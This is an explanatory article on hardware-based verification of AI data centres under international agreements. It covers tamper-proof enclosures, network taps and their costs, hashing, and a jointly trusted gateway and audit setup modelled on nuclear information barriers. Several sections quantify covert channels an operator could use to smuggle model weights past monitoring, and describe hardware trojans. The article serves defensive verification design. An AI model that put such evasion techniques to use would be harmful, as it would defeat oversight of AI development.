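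Published research agendas suggest that much work remains. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes a tamper-proof module for model weights as something to develop.

### Heat, repairs and bandwidth

A sealed box makes AI chips hard to cool. One Nvidia B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small room heater, so the eight in a server can produce 9.6 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled server, a sealed loop could carry heat to an exchanger at the box's wall.

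Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a modest precedent, a commercial security appliance with baffles behind its vents to block inserted objects. But the appliance's FIPS certification covers the security card inside, not the ventilated case, and nobody has shown that either of Petrie and Aarne's cooling ideas would withstand an attack by a state.

Repairs may be the bigger problem. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. At the same rate, the example site would have about 108 interruptions a day. Many would need only a restart, but technicians would still have to open enclosures often.

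Petrie and Aarne propose putting spare accelerators in each enclosure, so that the enclosure can stay shut when a few accelerators fail. This suits Nvidia's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, better than Google's TPUs, which pass data through neighbouring chips, so that one failed chip disrupts the routes. Larger enclosures are easier to design and use spares more efficiently, but they fail more often, and a single break-in exposes more chips.

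Bandwidth is a problem for any interlock close to the accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, up to 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over the PCIe link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all this traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the H100's own for memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe. These rough figures help explain why the designers favour the network card. For faster links, the designers suggest authenticating only a random sample of the data, which takes less computation but leaves the rest open to reading and alteration.

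### Trusting the added processor

The guarantee processor could itself contain a back door. Petrie and Aarne reply that it can be much smaller and simpler than a GPU, and that its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen processors with the published layout. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same check, and the majority result would be accepted.

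The enclosure is harder to check for hidden weaknesses. For example, a state that helped design it might deliberately leave it vulnerable to one kind of laser. Petrie and Aarne concede that such weaknesses may be very difficult to rule out, which is a serious problem if rivals have to build the device together.

### Who could switch the chips off?

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its accelerator unless the operator installed a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This would keep the rules current, but whoever signed the updates could disable the chips by withholding one, and few governments would accept that for their own data centres.

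The design offers some protection by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. Each update would also need signatures from k of n named parties, so that no party could impose new rules alone.

Voting still leaves an off-switch, because any n − k + 1 parties can block an update by refusing to sign. In an agreement between two states, requiring both signatures on an update would let either state stop the other's chips by withholding its signature for three months, while requiring only one would let either state rewrite the rules.

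A permanent fallback could let the chips keep running at reduced speed without new signatures. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a fallback that allows too much would make the agreement ineffective, and that nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the chip owners' cooperation.

A device used only for verification largely avoids this dispute. Updates can be voluntary because an operator who refuses one can keep running its chips and loses only the ability to certify compliance with the new rules. The device should read data without sitting in the data path, because an interlock with corrupted firmware could still cut off the accelerator.

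## What does a network tap on an AI cluster record, and what does it cost?

A network tap can copy the data passing through a cable without interrupting it, and engineers can install one without opening a server. An AI data centre has several networks that carry different data, so what a tap records depends on which cable it is attached to. Most of the published cost figures come from Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026. He estimates that the parts for tapping a large site's connections to the outside world would cost about 0.01% of the cost of the site. Tapping the networks inside the building would cost far more and be technically harder.

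### Three networks

| Network | What it connects | What it carries | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend (north-south) | The data centre and the outside world | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands and diagnostics | What people asked the machines to do, and what came out |
| Storage (east-west) | Servers and file systems | Datasets, model weights and checkpoints | Which data a training run read, and which models the servers loaded |
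| Compute (east-west) | Accelerators and other accelerators | Activations and gradients | Which computation a group of chips was sharing |

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and gradients are the corrections that training makes to its weights.

Frontend traffic is the easiest to cover because all of it has to pass through the few fibres that leave the building. A tap between racks would miss data exchanged by two GPUs in the same server, since that data doesn't use any cable between racks. Taps on the compute links between Google's pods could miss much more. A single pod can link more than 9,000 TPUs, so a company could train a frontier model inside one pod without those taps recording any of the traffic.

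Cankaya argues that the Verifier would need no other taps if the frontend record were perfect, because the operator has to send instructions to the machines and get results back through the frontend. He treats storage and compute taps as a backup in case the operator finds a way to hide messages in the frontend traffic.

Some operators keep the three networks physically separate, while others run storage and frontend traffic through the same switches. Separate cables make tapping easier because a cable's position is better evidence of where data went than an address written by the operator's software. According to MIRI, taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. They would therefore also have to cover the management network that technicians use to control servers remotely.

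### From a cable to a log

A passive tap is a piece of glass that splits the light in an optical fibre. Most of the light continues to its destination and the rest goes to a monitoring device. The splitter needs no power, adds no meaningful delay and cannot alter the data, but it weakens the signal.

An active tap receives the whole signal and retransmits it, so it can also delay or change the data. This is useful at the edge of the site, where an operator might hide a message in the timing of packets (the small pieces that networks divide data into) or in spare bits of their headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information. An active tap can make the timing regular and rewrite the headers in a standard form. The added delay matters little there, because a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. GPUs that share a computation wait for each other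 far more often, so Cankaya prefers passive taps on the internal networks.

Behind either kind of tap, the same few steps turn the signal into evidence:

1. A receiver converts the light into bits.
2. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, finds the start of each packet and separates its headers from its contents.
3. The FPGA hashes the contents.
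4. It adds the time, signs the result and sends it to the Verifier's log.

The Prover keeps the contents. If the Verifier later challenges a hash, the Prover has to produce the data it was computed from for a secure set of computers to check.

The second step is necessary because network software puts new, often random values in the headers, and operators rarely keep them. If the FPGA hashed headers and contents together, the Prover could not reproduce the hash later, even with an accurate copy of every prompt and answer. The Verifier could store the headers instead, but Cankaya estimates that this would roughly triple the Verifier's storage needs.

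### Less than one gigabit per second for 256 GPUs

Cankaya's estimate of frontend traffic starts from figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published about its own service. DeepSeek uses some servers to read prompts and others to generate answers, in a ratio of 4 to 18. In a unit of 32 eight-GPU servers, that comes to about 6 servers for reading and 26 for generating. Each generating server produces about 14,800 tokens per second, so the unit produces

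26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second.

When a service streams an answer, it commonly sends each token in its own message, along with an identifier, a time and the name of the model. A message containing only the word "Hello" takes 228 characters in OpenAI's format. Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes per token:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

Prompts add only about 1.8 megabytes per second, because a whole prompt can travel in one message. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could therefore handle the frontend traffic of all 256 GPUs.

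The example site's 780 units would send and receive about 600 Gb/s in total. To be cautious, Cankaya multiplies this by 100 and prices taps for 60,000 Gb/s.

| Part | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA that handles 400 Gb/s | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Transceiver, which converts between light and electrical signals | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| All parts | | | $885,000 |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs in units of this design, cost about $9.3 billion. The parts would cost just under 0.01% of that.

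### What real traffic might contain

The estimate assumes about 1,500 tokens per GPU per second, and newer hardware can be faster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites measurements of DeepSeek's R1 model reaching on the order of 10,000 tokens per GPU per second. At that rate, one unit would send about 5 Gb/s, still well within the allowance.

Images would add traffic too. In Cankaya's tests on H100s, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. But that comparison leaves out the wrapping around each token, which accounts for nearly all of the 250 bytes per token. If the text takes about four bytes per token, image generation would produce only about five times the estimated traffic.

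The biggest unknown is the amount of traffic other than prompts and answers, which may include training data, software, backups and copies of models exchanged with other sites. Cankaya had no data on the typical mix of traffic at the edge of an AI cluster. He describes his figure as the minimum traffic for a site doing as much inference as it can, and he chose the factor of 100 as a safety margin without measurements.

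Traffic would have to be about 10,000 times the basic estimate before the parts cost 1% as much as the site, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion about cost. The mix of traffic matters more for what an operator could hide. At 1,500 tokens per second per GPU, the site produces about 300 million tokens per second. Smuggling out 0.1% of that with compact encoding would take about 5 to 10 megabits per second, or less than 0.002% of the estimated traffic. Answers leave little room for hidden data if the Verifier can recompute them from the prompts, but it can't recompute a temperature reading or an exact timestamp. Cankaya considers the capacity of such hidden channels the most important unknown in judging whether frontend taps alone are enough.

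The $885,000 also covers only parts, not installation, spare equipment, or the guards and inspected wiring needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. Failures could be expensive too, because a failed active tap cuts off the machines behind it. At $2 per million tokens, a unit producing 385,000 tokens per second earns about $67,000 a day, so spare taps would be worth buying even if they doubled the cost of the parts.

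### Taps on storage

Storage traffic is much heavier. Each 256-GPU unit has 128 storage ports that run at 200 Gb/s, for a total capacity of 25,600 Gb/s. Keeping a full copy of the traffic through them would take at least as much storage as the data centre has. Cankaya therefore proposes recording only hashes and times, while the Prover keeps the data at least until someone has checked it.

The taps would not need to handle every port at full speed, because storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's documentation for its own file system shows peaks of about 40 gigabytes per second and an average of about 3. Cankaya assumes that average use is about 6% of capacity, and that several units can share a group of taps with enough processing power for twice the average, or about 3,000 Gb/s per unit. The operator would have to avoid filling all the storage links at once, and the taps could check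 for violations.

He expects the FPGAs to cost $15,000 to $30,000 per unit and the optical receivers $20,000 to $30,000. Together they make up about 0.3% to 0.5% of a unit's $12 million cost, or $28 million to $47 million for the whole site. These figures assume three to six FPGAs per unit, each handling at least 500 Gb/s. At the 400 Gb/s he assumes for frontend taps, a unit would need eight FPGAs, and their combined share with the receivers would rise to 0.5% to 0.6%.

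For that money, the Verifier would learn when a server loaded a model from storage and whether its hash matched a listed one. This would help expose an unlisted model at the example site, but not forbidden work by an approved model already in the GPUs' memory, because that work might not require anything new from storage.

### Sampling the compute network

On the compute network, even hashing everything is impractical. A unit that shares a training run with other units could have eight switches for the purpose, each with 64 ports running at 400 Gb/s. Their combined capacity is

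8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204,800 Gb/s.

At full speed, one unit would exchange about 2.2 billion gigabytes a day.

Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every fibre but recording only a small random sample of the traffic. The split-off light from 256 fibres would go to an optical switch, which would connect one fibre at a time to an FPGA without the operator knowing which. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would produce about 20 Gb/s of data for the FPGA to process. The optical switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With the remaining parts, the total would be about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's cost.

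Such a small sample can still be informative. A single set of gradients reflects a whole batch of training examples, and a slice of the cache that a language model keeps while it runs can depend on tens of thousands of tokens. If the operator trained a secret model on eight units for a month, each unit's sample would contain the equivalent of about four minutes of full traffic. The Verifier would have to work out whether the sampled data belonged to a declared job. Cankaya wants the operator to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, because searching an entire recomputed job for a match would take far too long.

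Hashes are less useful here than at the edge because repeating a computation on GPUs can give slightly different numbers, which would not match the original hash. The taps may therefore have to store the sampled numbers instead of hashes. These numbers are confidential and need stronger protection than hashes do.

The amount of traffic between servers can help distinguish training from inference, even without the traffic's contents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two servers with two A100 GPUs each and measured the traffic between them. Training a small model sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times the 10 or so kilobytes per second sent during inference. But in their main language-model test, the whole model fitted in one server. Companies often spread one large model over many servers, which then have to exchange far more data during inference. The difference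 should therefore be clearest in traffic between complete copies of a model, such as those in separate 256-GPU units.

### Too little light

A passive splitter has to leave enough light for the normal receiver while diverting enough for the tap. A loss of 3 decibels (dB) halves the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it. Losses along a link add up, and the link fails if the total exceeds its loss budget.

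Consider a 400 Gb/s link with a budget of 2.7 dB, which Cankaya gives as the unfavourable case for one common type. Four connectors at 0.35 dB each use up 1.4 dB. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light costs the main signal

−10 log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 dB,

plus up to 0.3 dB for imperfections and joints. About 0.5 dB remains. Diverting 30% would break the link, since NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP* gives a typical loss of about 2 dB for the main signal at that ratio.

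Cankaya judges that diverting 5% or 10% of the light would work on the links between units. But how much light a link can spare varies, and data from Meta's data centres show that the amount reaching receivers differs widely. He expects even a 0.5 dB loss to cause measurably more failures across a large site. He favours 5% where possible because a brief failure on one link can interrupt a whole training run.

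The tap receives very little light. A typical transmitter sends about 1 to 2 milliwatts, so diverting 10% gives the tap 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. One laboratory receiver needed about 0.107 milliwatts, so it would work with most transmitters but not the weakest. Diverting 5% would require a more sensitive type of detector, which manufacturers already sell for long-distance links. The next generation of links sends data twice as fast, and the best comparable receiver for it needs about 0.33 milliwatts, so taps on those links would probably need to amplify the light first.

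The type of fibre also affects how well a tap works. Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which allows the light only one path. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres and works with cheaper lasers, so data centres often use it for short links. Light takes many paths through the wider core, which blurs the signal over distance, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use. Splitters also tend to lose more light on multimode fibre. When 30% of the light goes to the tap, Profitap's *MOD-TAP* (2017) lists a maximum loss for the main signal of 2.4 dB on multimode fibre and 1.9 dB on single-mode fibre.

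Cankaya considers passive taps on multimode links impractical. The operator could instead install single-mode fibre and transceivers at one level of the network. This would add about 0.1% to the cost of a site if the buyer specified it from the start, or about 1% if engineers had to replace equipment already in use. That replacement is the main reason his estimate for compute taps ranges from 0.2% to 1.5%, or $19 million to $140 million for the example site. Storage links may need the same change, which would add about $40,000 per unit. The need should shrink because the industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway.

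The fibres in Google's TPU pods carry light of the same wavelength in both directions, so a tap would need an extra component to separate the two signals. That component loses a lot of light, and the pods' optical switches already account for much of the loss the links can tolerate.

### Racks joined by copper

Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs with copper cables, which carry electrical signals that a tap cannot split passively. On the fastest copper links, the signal can lose up to 45 dB, which leaves about one part in 30,000 of its original power. A tap would have to reconstruct the data electronically and send it on.

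The rack's switches could copy a sample of the data passing through them. This would add no delay, but only Nvidia, which makes these racks' switches, could build it. Another option is to read the data from retimers, small chips that clean up a signal partway along a cable. Retimers already reconstruct the data internally, but their makers would have to add a connection for reading it. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each time a signal passes through one. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

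The blind spot will grow as racks get bigger. Nvidia plans a system called NVL576, and Cankaya thinks one such rack could train a model that would count as frontier today. Traffic inside the rack would never reach an optical tap, so the Verifier would have to rely on the data entering and leaving it. That would make frontend and storage taps more important.

### Hashing at 400 gigabits per second

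After analysing tap hardware, the engineering firm Amodo Design tested whether existing computers could hash the traffic fast enough. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* reports the results for a single 400 Gb/s link.

The number of packets matters as much as the amount of data. A 400 Gb/s link can carry up to 595 million of the smallest packets per second, but only about 32 million packets of 1,500 bytes. Each hash also has to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one by chance. With N possible hashes, the expected number of packets before the first such collision is about

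√(πN / 2).

At the highest packet rate, 64-bit hashes would collide after about nine seconds and 128-bit hashes after about 1,200 years, so Amodo Design set 128 bits as the minimum.

The engineers sent artificial traffic to a server with a 32-core processor and tried three families of hashing algorithm: SipHash, AES-GMAC and BLAKE3.

| Packet size | Could the server keep up? |
|---|---|
| 64 to 512 bytes | No, with any algorithm |
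| 1,500 bytes | Yes, with SipHash or AES-GMAC |
| 4,096 bytes | Yes, with SipHash or AES-GMAC |
| 9,000 bytes | Yes, with all three |

They also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, which would take much less space than a server. Its 16 general-purpose cores were too slow. Its built-in encryption circuits levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to travel from the card's memory to the circuits and back.

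These results suggest that frontend taps would be affordable even with a full server for each link, since two 400 Gb/s links could carry the estimated 600 Gb/s for the entire example site. Inside the building, putting a server on each of the 256 compute fibres in every unit would take about 200,000 servers, one for each GPU. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips, but it had not yet tested an FPGA.

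Cankaya's cost estimate depends on that untested step. He assumes the SHA-3 hash function and relies on published results for separate circuits. Twelve copies of one published SHA-3 circuit could hash about 410 Gb/s using 13% of a $4,000 FPGA, and reading the packet headers would take another 5% to 10%. That would leave most of the FPGA free, but nobody has shown the complete design working on a live AI cluster.

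Unlike SHA-3, Amodo's two fastest algorithms, SipHash and AES-GMAC, require a secret key, and they protect the log only while the Prover doesn't know the key. But to confirm that the tap isn't leaking its secrets, the Prover would want to recompute the hashes. It can do this if the tap uses SHA-3. With SipHash or AES-GMAC, the Verifier would have to reveal the key after both sides had fixed the log.

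At 1,500 bytes per packet, a log of 128-bit hashes for one busy link would grow by about 45 terabytes a day. A reader suggested combining the hashes into a tree and storing only the top hash, since the Prover has to keep the original data anyway. The more basic problem is agreeing on exactly what to hash, so that the Prover can reproduce the same bytes months later. Amodo calls this the most important open question.

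Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built prototypes with physical taps. Taps for more difficult links may take longer to develop. According to *Fides*, an independent software project that simulates parts of such a system, an Amodo status report listed work on new types of tap as not started.

### Stock exchanges and secret networks

Financial markets already use much of this equipment. Traders can profit from concealing their actions for a fraction of a second, so exchanges and regulators need complete, precisely timed records. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices from Metamako, now part of Arista Networks, to capture the traffic of traders whose computers sit in its data centre. LDA's NeoTap X records traffic at 100 Gb/s, with timestamps accurate to 100 trillionths of a second, and holds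 60 terabytes. Some commercial taps also include a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, so the monitoring equipment cannot send anything back into the network.

Classified networks offer a precedent for protecting the device itself. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card that is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. Engineers load the card's final design in a secure facility after the chip has left the factory, so someone who tampered with the chip during manufacture would not know exactly what circuit it would contain.

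These examples are good evidence that the hardware can record fast traffic accurately. They are weaker evidence for Cankaya's claim that mutually distrustful parties already use such devices successfully. Deutsche Börse controls the building where its taps sit, and a trader who objects can trade elsewhere or go to court. Governments that use the Infodas card rely on an approval from an ally. At the example site, the Prover controls the building and the Verifier may be a hostile state, so each would need its own way to check the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a gateway for this purpose at the edge of the site, combining active and passive taps.

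## How can rivals rely on the same device without trusting each other's chips?

A gateway at the edge of the 200,000-GPU site would handle customers' prompts and answers in readable form, so the Verifier would worry that it had been corrupted and the Prover would worry that it was spying. A hash looks like random noise, so a corrupt device could replace a 256-bit hash with 256 bits of encrypted secrets, and nobody could tell by looking at the output.

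Building one device together and inspecting it thoroughly would help only if inspectors could tell a clean chip from a sabotaged one.

### Why inspecting the chip is not enough

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers changed only the dopants, the impurities that give each part of a chip its electrical properties. The circuit layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. EEJournal reports that researchers in Tallinn showed how someone could add a trojan to the masks, the patterns a factory uses to print chips. A chip could therefore contain a trojan even if its designer was honest.

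In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed defences from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. The attacks they cover include malicious circuits from outside suppliers and swapping the silicon inside a finished package. No software update can repair a chip compromised in these ways once it is in use. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral authorities to check them.

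Thorough inspection also tends to destroy the chip, so inspectors can take apart a random sample from a batch but not the chip they are going to use. If they claim to have found a trojan, the inspection may have damaged the evidence. Participants in a forum discussion, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, asked how anyone could then check their claim, but did not settle on a protocol.

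### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

American nuclear laboratories have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, while the warhead's owner wants to keep the design secret. The laboratories built computers called information barriers, which analyse a radiation measurement and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

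Brookhaven National Laboratory's version was CIVET. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues evaluated it with Russian experts in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (2001). CIVET had a single custom circuit board, no operating system and a simple processor whose full specification was open to inspection. The inspecting side supplied a memory card with a check value for every word of the program, and the machine halted if a word didn't match its value. The Russian experts praised the simple hardware and detailed documentation, but found that the software used commercial libraries they had no description of.

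Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). According to *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001), the country that owned the warhead had to supply the device because protecting classified information took priority. TRIS had two processors in a welded steel case with a steel plate between them. One processor handled the secret measurement. While it held secret data, it could send the other processor only numbered message codes, as light through pinholes in the plate. To check the firmware, an inspector entered a key and compared the resulting hash with one from an identical device known to be genuine.

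TRIS still had gaps. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* notes that the first version's signal analyser sat outside the protected case, and that the firmware check did not cover data held on one logic chip. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe a third in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*.

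An earlier Sandia system had confirmed the identity of plutonium components at an American weapons plant since 1994, according to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, so the measurement was not the main obstacle. But at that plant, the same country owned the plutonium and the detector. Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, considers the main problem to be an electronic barrier that an inspector can authenticate.

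*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one radiation detector had been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, a simple neutron counter that confirmed an object was not a nuclear weapon. No treaty had allowed measurements to confirm that an object was a warhead, so the lack of use reflects politics as well as engineering. The comparison is still discouraging for AI verification, because TRIS reduced each measurement to 17 numbers, whereas the edge of the example site would carry an estimated 600 gigabits per second.

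Polack and colleagues suggest that the two parties supply alternate modules in a measuring system, so that each controls what goes into the other's modules and sees what comes out. The gateway for AI data centres applies much the same idea to network traffic.

### One packet through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues do without a jointly trusted processor. Each side brings devices that it trusts, and optical splitters let the other side see what those devices send. The gateway sits where encryption from the outside world ends, between the internet connection and the site's internal network. Suppose a packet carrying part of a model's answer is on its way out:

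1. The packet reaches an active warden, which is an active tap used to remove hidden messages. The warden replaces header values that the operator could have chosen freely, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers, with random values that the two sides generated together. It fills unused space with zeros.
2. The warden records the replacements in a table, so that it can translate the customer's replies back. Both sides compare its output with their shared list of random values.
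3. The warden briefly stores the packet and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. The Verifier's processor hashes the contents, usually for a group of packets at once.
5. The hash passes through a device belonging to the Prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and sends it on at a set time. This removes anything that the Verifier's processor might have hidden in the light or the timing.
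6. A splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything on its way to the Verifier. The Prover hashes its own copy of the packets and compares the results. Another splitter lets the Verifier's processor check that the Prover's device passed the hash on unchanged.

The gateway doesn't add timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data. Each side notes the time when it receives the hash.

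The choice of port number alone can carry a lot of data. A sender that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 transmits one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. A site that opens its own connections can typically choose among 28,232 ports, which gives it almost 15 bits per connection.

Correct hashes can also leak information if the data behind them are easy to guess. If each hash covered a message with one token and no unpredictable details, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the answer. Longer messages are harder to guess. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second could try about 5.2 × 10²⁰ messages in a month. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that covers every message of up to

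log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7 tokens.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, or hashing 100 packets together.

The gateway can't remove every way to smuggle data out. Their estimates for the channels that remain, applied to the example site, differ enormously in size:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in models' answers | 40 megabits per second | Exact recomputation of the answers |
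| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits per second on a 100 Gb/s link | A fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order set by the warden |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits per day | Checks for unusual failure rates |

At 40 megabits per second, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Rewriting the headers does not limit this channel, and closing it depends on how exactly someone can recompute the answers later.

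### Tossing a coin with an adversary

If one side chose the random header values alone, it could use them to send messages. Fixed values would prevent this, but predictable sequence numbers would make it easier for outsiders to hijack connections. So the two sides choose the values together.

Suppose the warden needs a four-bit number. The Prover's device picks 1011 and the Verifier's picks 0110. Each first sends the other a hash of its number. Only 16 numbers are possible, so each device also has to include a long random string in the hash, or the other could find the number by trying all 16. After both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and strings and check them against the hashes. They then combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

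1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

Without the hashes, the side that revealed its number last could choose the result. If the Prover wanted 0000 and had already seen 0110, it would answer 0110. The hashes prevent this by making the Prover commit to its number before it sees the Verifier's. As long as one side chooses its number at random, all 16 results are equally likely whatever the other side does.

A device could still withhold its number after computing an unfavorable result, but the other side would notice. The devices also prepare the values in bulk, and the warden uses them strictly in order, so the exchange doesn't delay any packets. An operator who knew the coming values could still open and close dummy connections until a useful value was next in line for an accomplice. Cankaya and colleagues count opening and closing connections among the channels they can't fully eliminate.

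TRIS also used joint randomness. The host and the inspector each supplied a random seed, and the device derived its signing key from both, so neither could work out the key from its own seed alone. The same approach could generate encryption keys inside a data centre, where an operator might otherwise hide messages in its choice of keys.

### Three computers, one verdict

Someone eventually has to examine the data behind some of the hashes, and neither side would trust the other's computer to do it. Cankaya proposes an auditing environment with at least three sets of computers, each built from different suppliers' hardware and software. The Prover trusts one set, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. All the sets stay inside the Prover's data centre, disconnected from every other network, so that confidential records never leave it.

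The Verifier starts an audit by sending in the hashes it wants to examine. They travel over a one-way optical link, which has a laser but no light detector at the sending end and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. The Prover can add splitters to confirm that no light travels back.

The Prover then supplies the records behind those hashes, and splitters deliver the same records to all three sets of computers. Each set checks the records against the hashes, recomputes the declared work and tests whether the rules allowed it. The environment releases a verdict only if all three agree. If they find no problem, the verdict may contain only the hashes the Verifier sent. If they find a violation, the verdict could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

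Each side is protected by its own computer because the two computers' outputs must agree. The Prover would have to corrupt the Verifier's computer to get a false verdict of compliance. The Verifier could smuggle out part of a model only by making the Prover's computer produce exactly the same output.

But the rule also lets a guilty Prover block a verdict. If the other two computers detect secret training, the Prover's computer can report that everything is fine, and the Verifier learns only that the computers disagreed. A violation would look like a malfunction until an investigation showed otherwise. The third computer would help the investigation because its result would match one of the others.

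### A fast computer that does not know the answer

Recomputing a large model's work takes powerful hardware, which is too complicated to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes that each side pair a small trusted device, called the instructor, with a fast untrusted one, called the executor. The instructor does only simple tasks, such as comparing bits and managing memory, and could be a custom FPGA. The executor could be an ordinary AI server.

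Suppose the Prover claims that an approved model M answered prompt x with y. The instructor sends M and x to the executor but withholds y. The executor returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with y. Withholding y prevents a corrupt executor from copying it, so the simplest way for the executor to pass is to run the model.

This protection isn't complete, because the Prover may have influenced the input. An accomplice could send the site a prompt with the desired answer hidden in it, and a corrupt executor could look for the hidden answer and return it. Vanier and colleagues described a similar trick with warheads, in which a radioactive label on an object would trigger a false result. The Prover would need to have corrupted both the Verifier's executor and the third party's beforehand. That is harder than corrupting one machine, but the executors are the most complicated hardware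 in the design and the most likely to come from the same few companies.

### What the two sides would have to trust instead

The design lets rivals trust optics, guards and independent suppliers instead of shared chips. The optics are the strongest part. One common type of splitter is made of fused glass fibres. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or swap it out at short notice and test it in a laboratory.

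However, the receiver behind each splitter needs a sophisticated signal-processing chip. Cankaya notes that making such chips trustworthy for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. He proposes that each side distrust any chip it didn't make and assemble at home. The United States and China might meet that standard for simple devices. Most other countries would have to rely on an ally's chips, which brings back a weaker form of the original problem.

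The guards have a harder job than the optics because they have to stop extra cables, radio transmitters, and signals sent through power lines or even as heat. At the main site, the Verifier can tolerate a very slow leak because meaningful results usually contain a lot of data. In the auditing environment, the Verifier's own programmable computers handle model weights and customers' data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The environment might fit in three racks, so guarding it closely is more realistic than guarding a whole data centre as closely. But if every site has its own auditing environment, the Prover has many to protect. Sharing one would reduce that number, but sites would have to send encrypted records to it.

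Independence between suppliers is the hardest assumption to check. The Prover already controls its own computer, so an attack requires secretly controlling the other two. Suppose it has a 1% chance of controlling each. If their weaknesses are independent, its chance of controlling both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both contain the same flawed part, its chance rises to about 1%.

Chips from different brands may still come from the same factory. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), most chip designers have no factories of their own and depend on outside ones, especially for the most advanced chips. Shared software is another weakness. If all three computers run the same program to judge whether work was allowed, a record designed to exploit a bug in that program would get past all of them. Separate programs would avoid this, but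 they would give conflicting results by accident more often.

### Faults, disputes and deliberate errors

Cankaya wants the two sides to respond differently to different kinds of audit failure. If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the audit outright. If the data match but the recomputed answer doesn't, the Prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree with each other, one of them may be broken or corrupt. The last two cases call for agreed steps of escalating disclosure. Cankaya leaves the details of those steps open because they are partly political.

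He also hasn't settled how the Verifier would learn of a disagreement. The alarm needs a channel that the Prover can't block and the Verifier can't use to steal data.

The Verifier can also use errors to learn secrets. Its computer could deliberately give a wrong result whenever it found a particular secret, and the missing verdict would tell the Verifier that the secret was there. Cankaya says each fault leaks one bit and proposes a limit on the number of faults, beyond which they would arouse suspicion.

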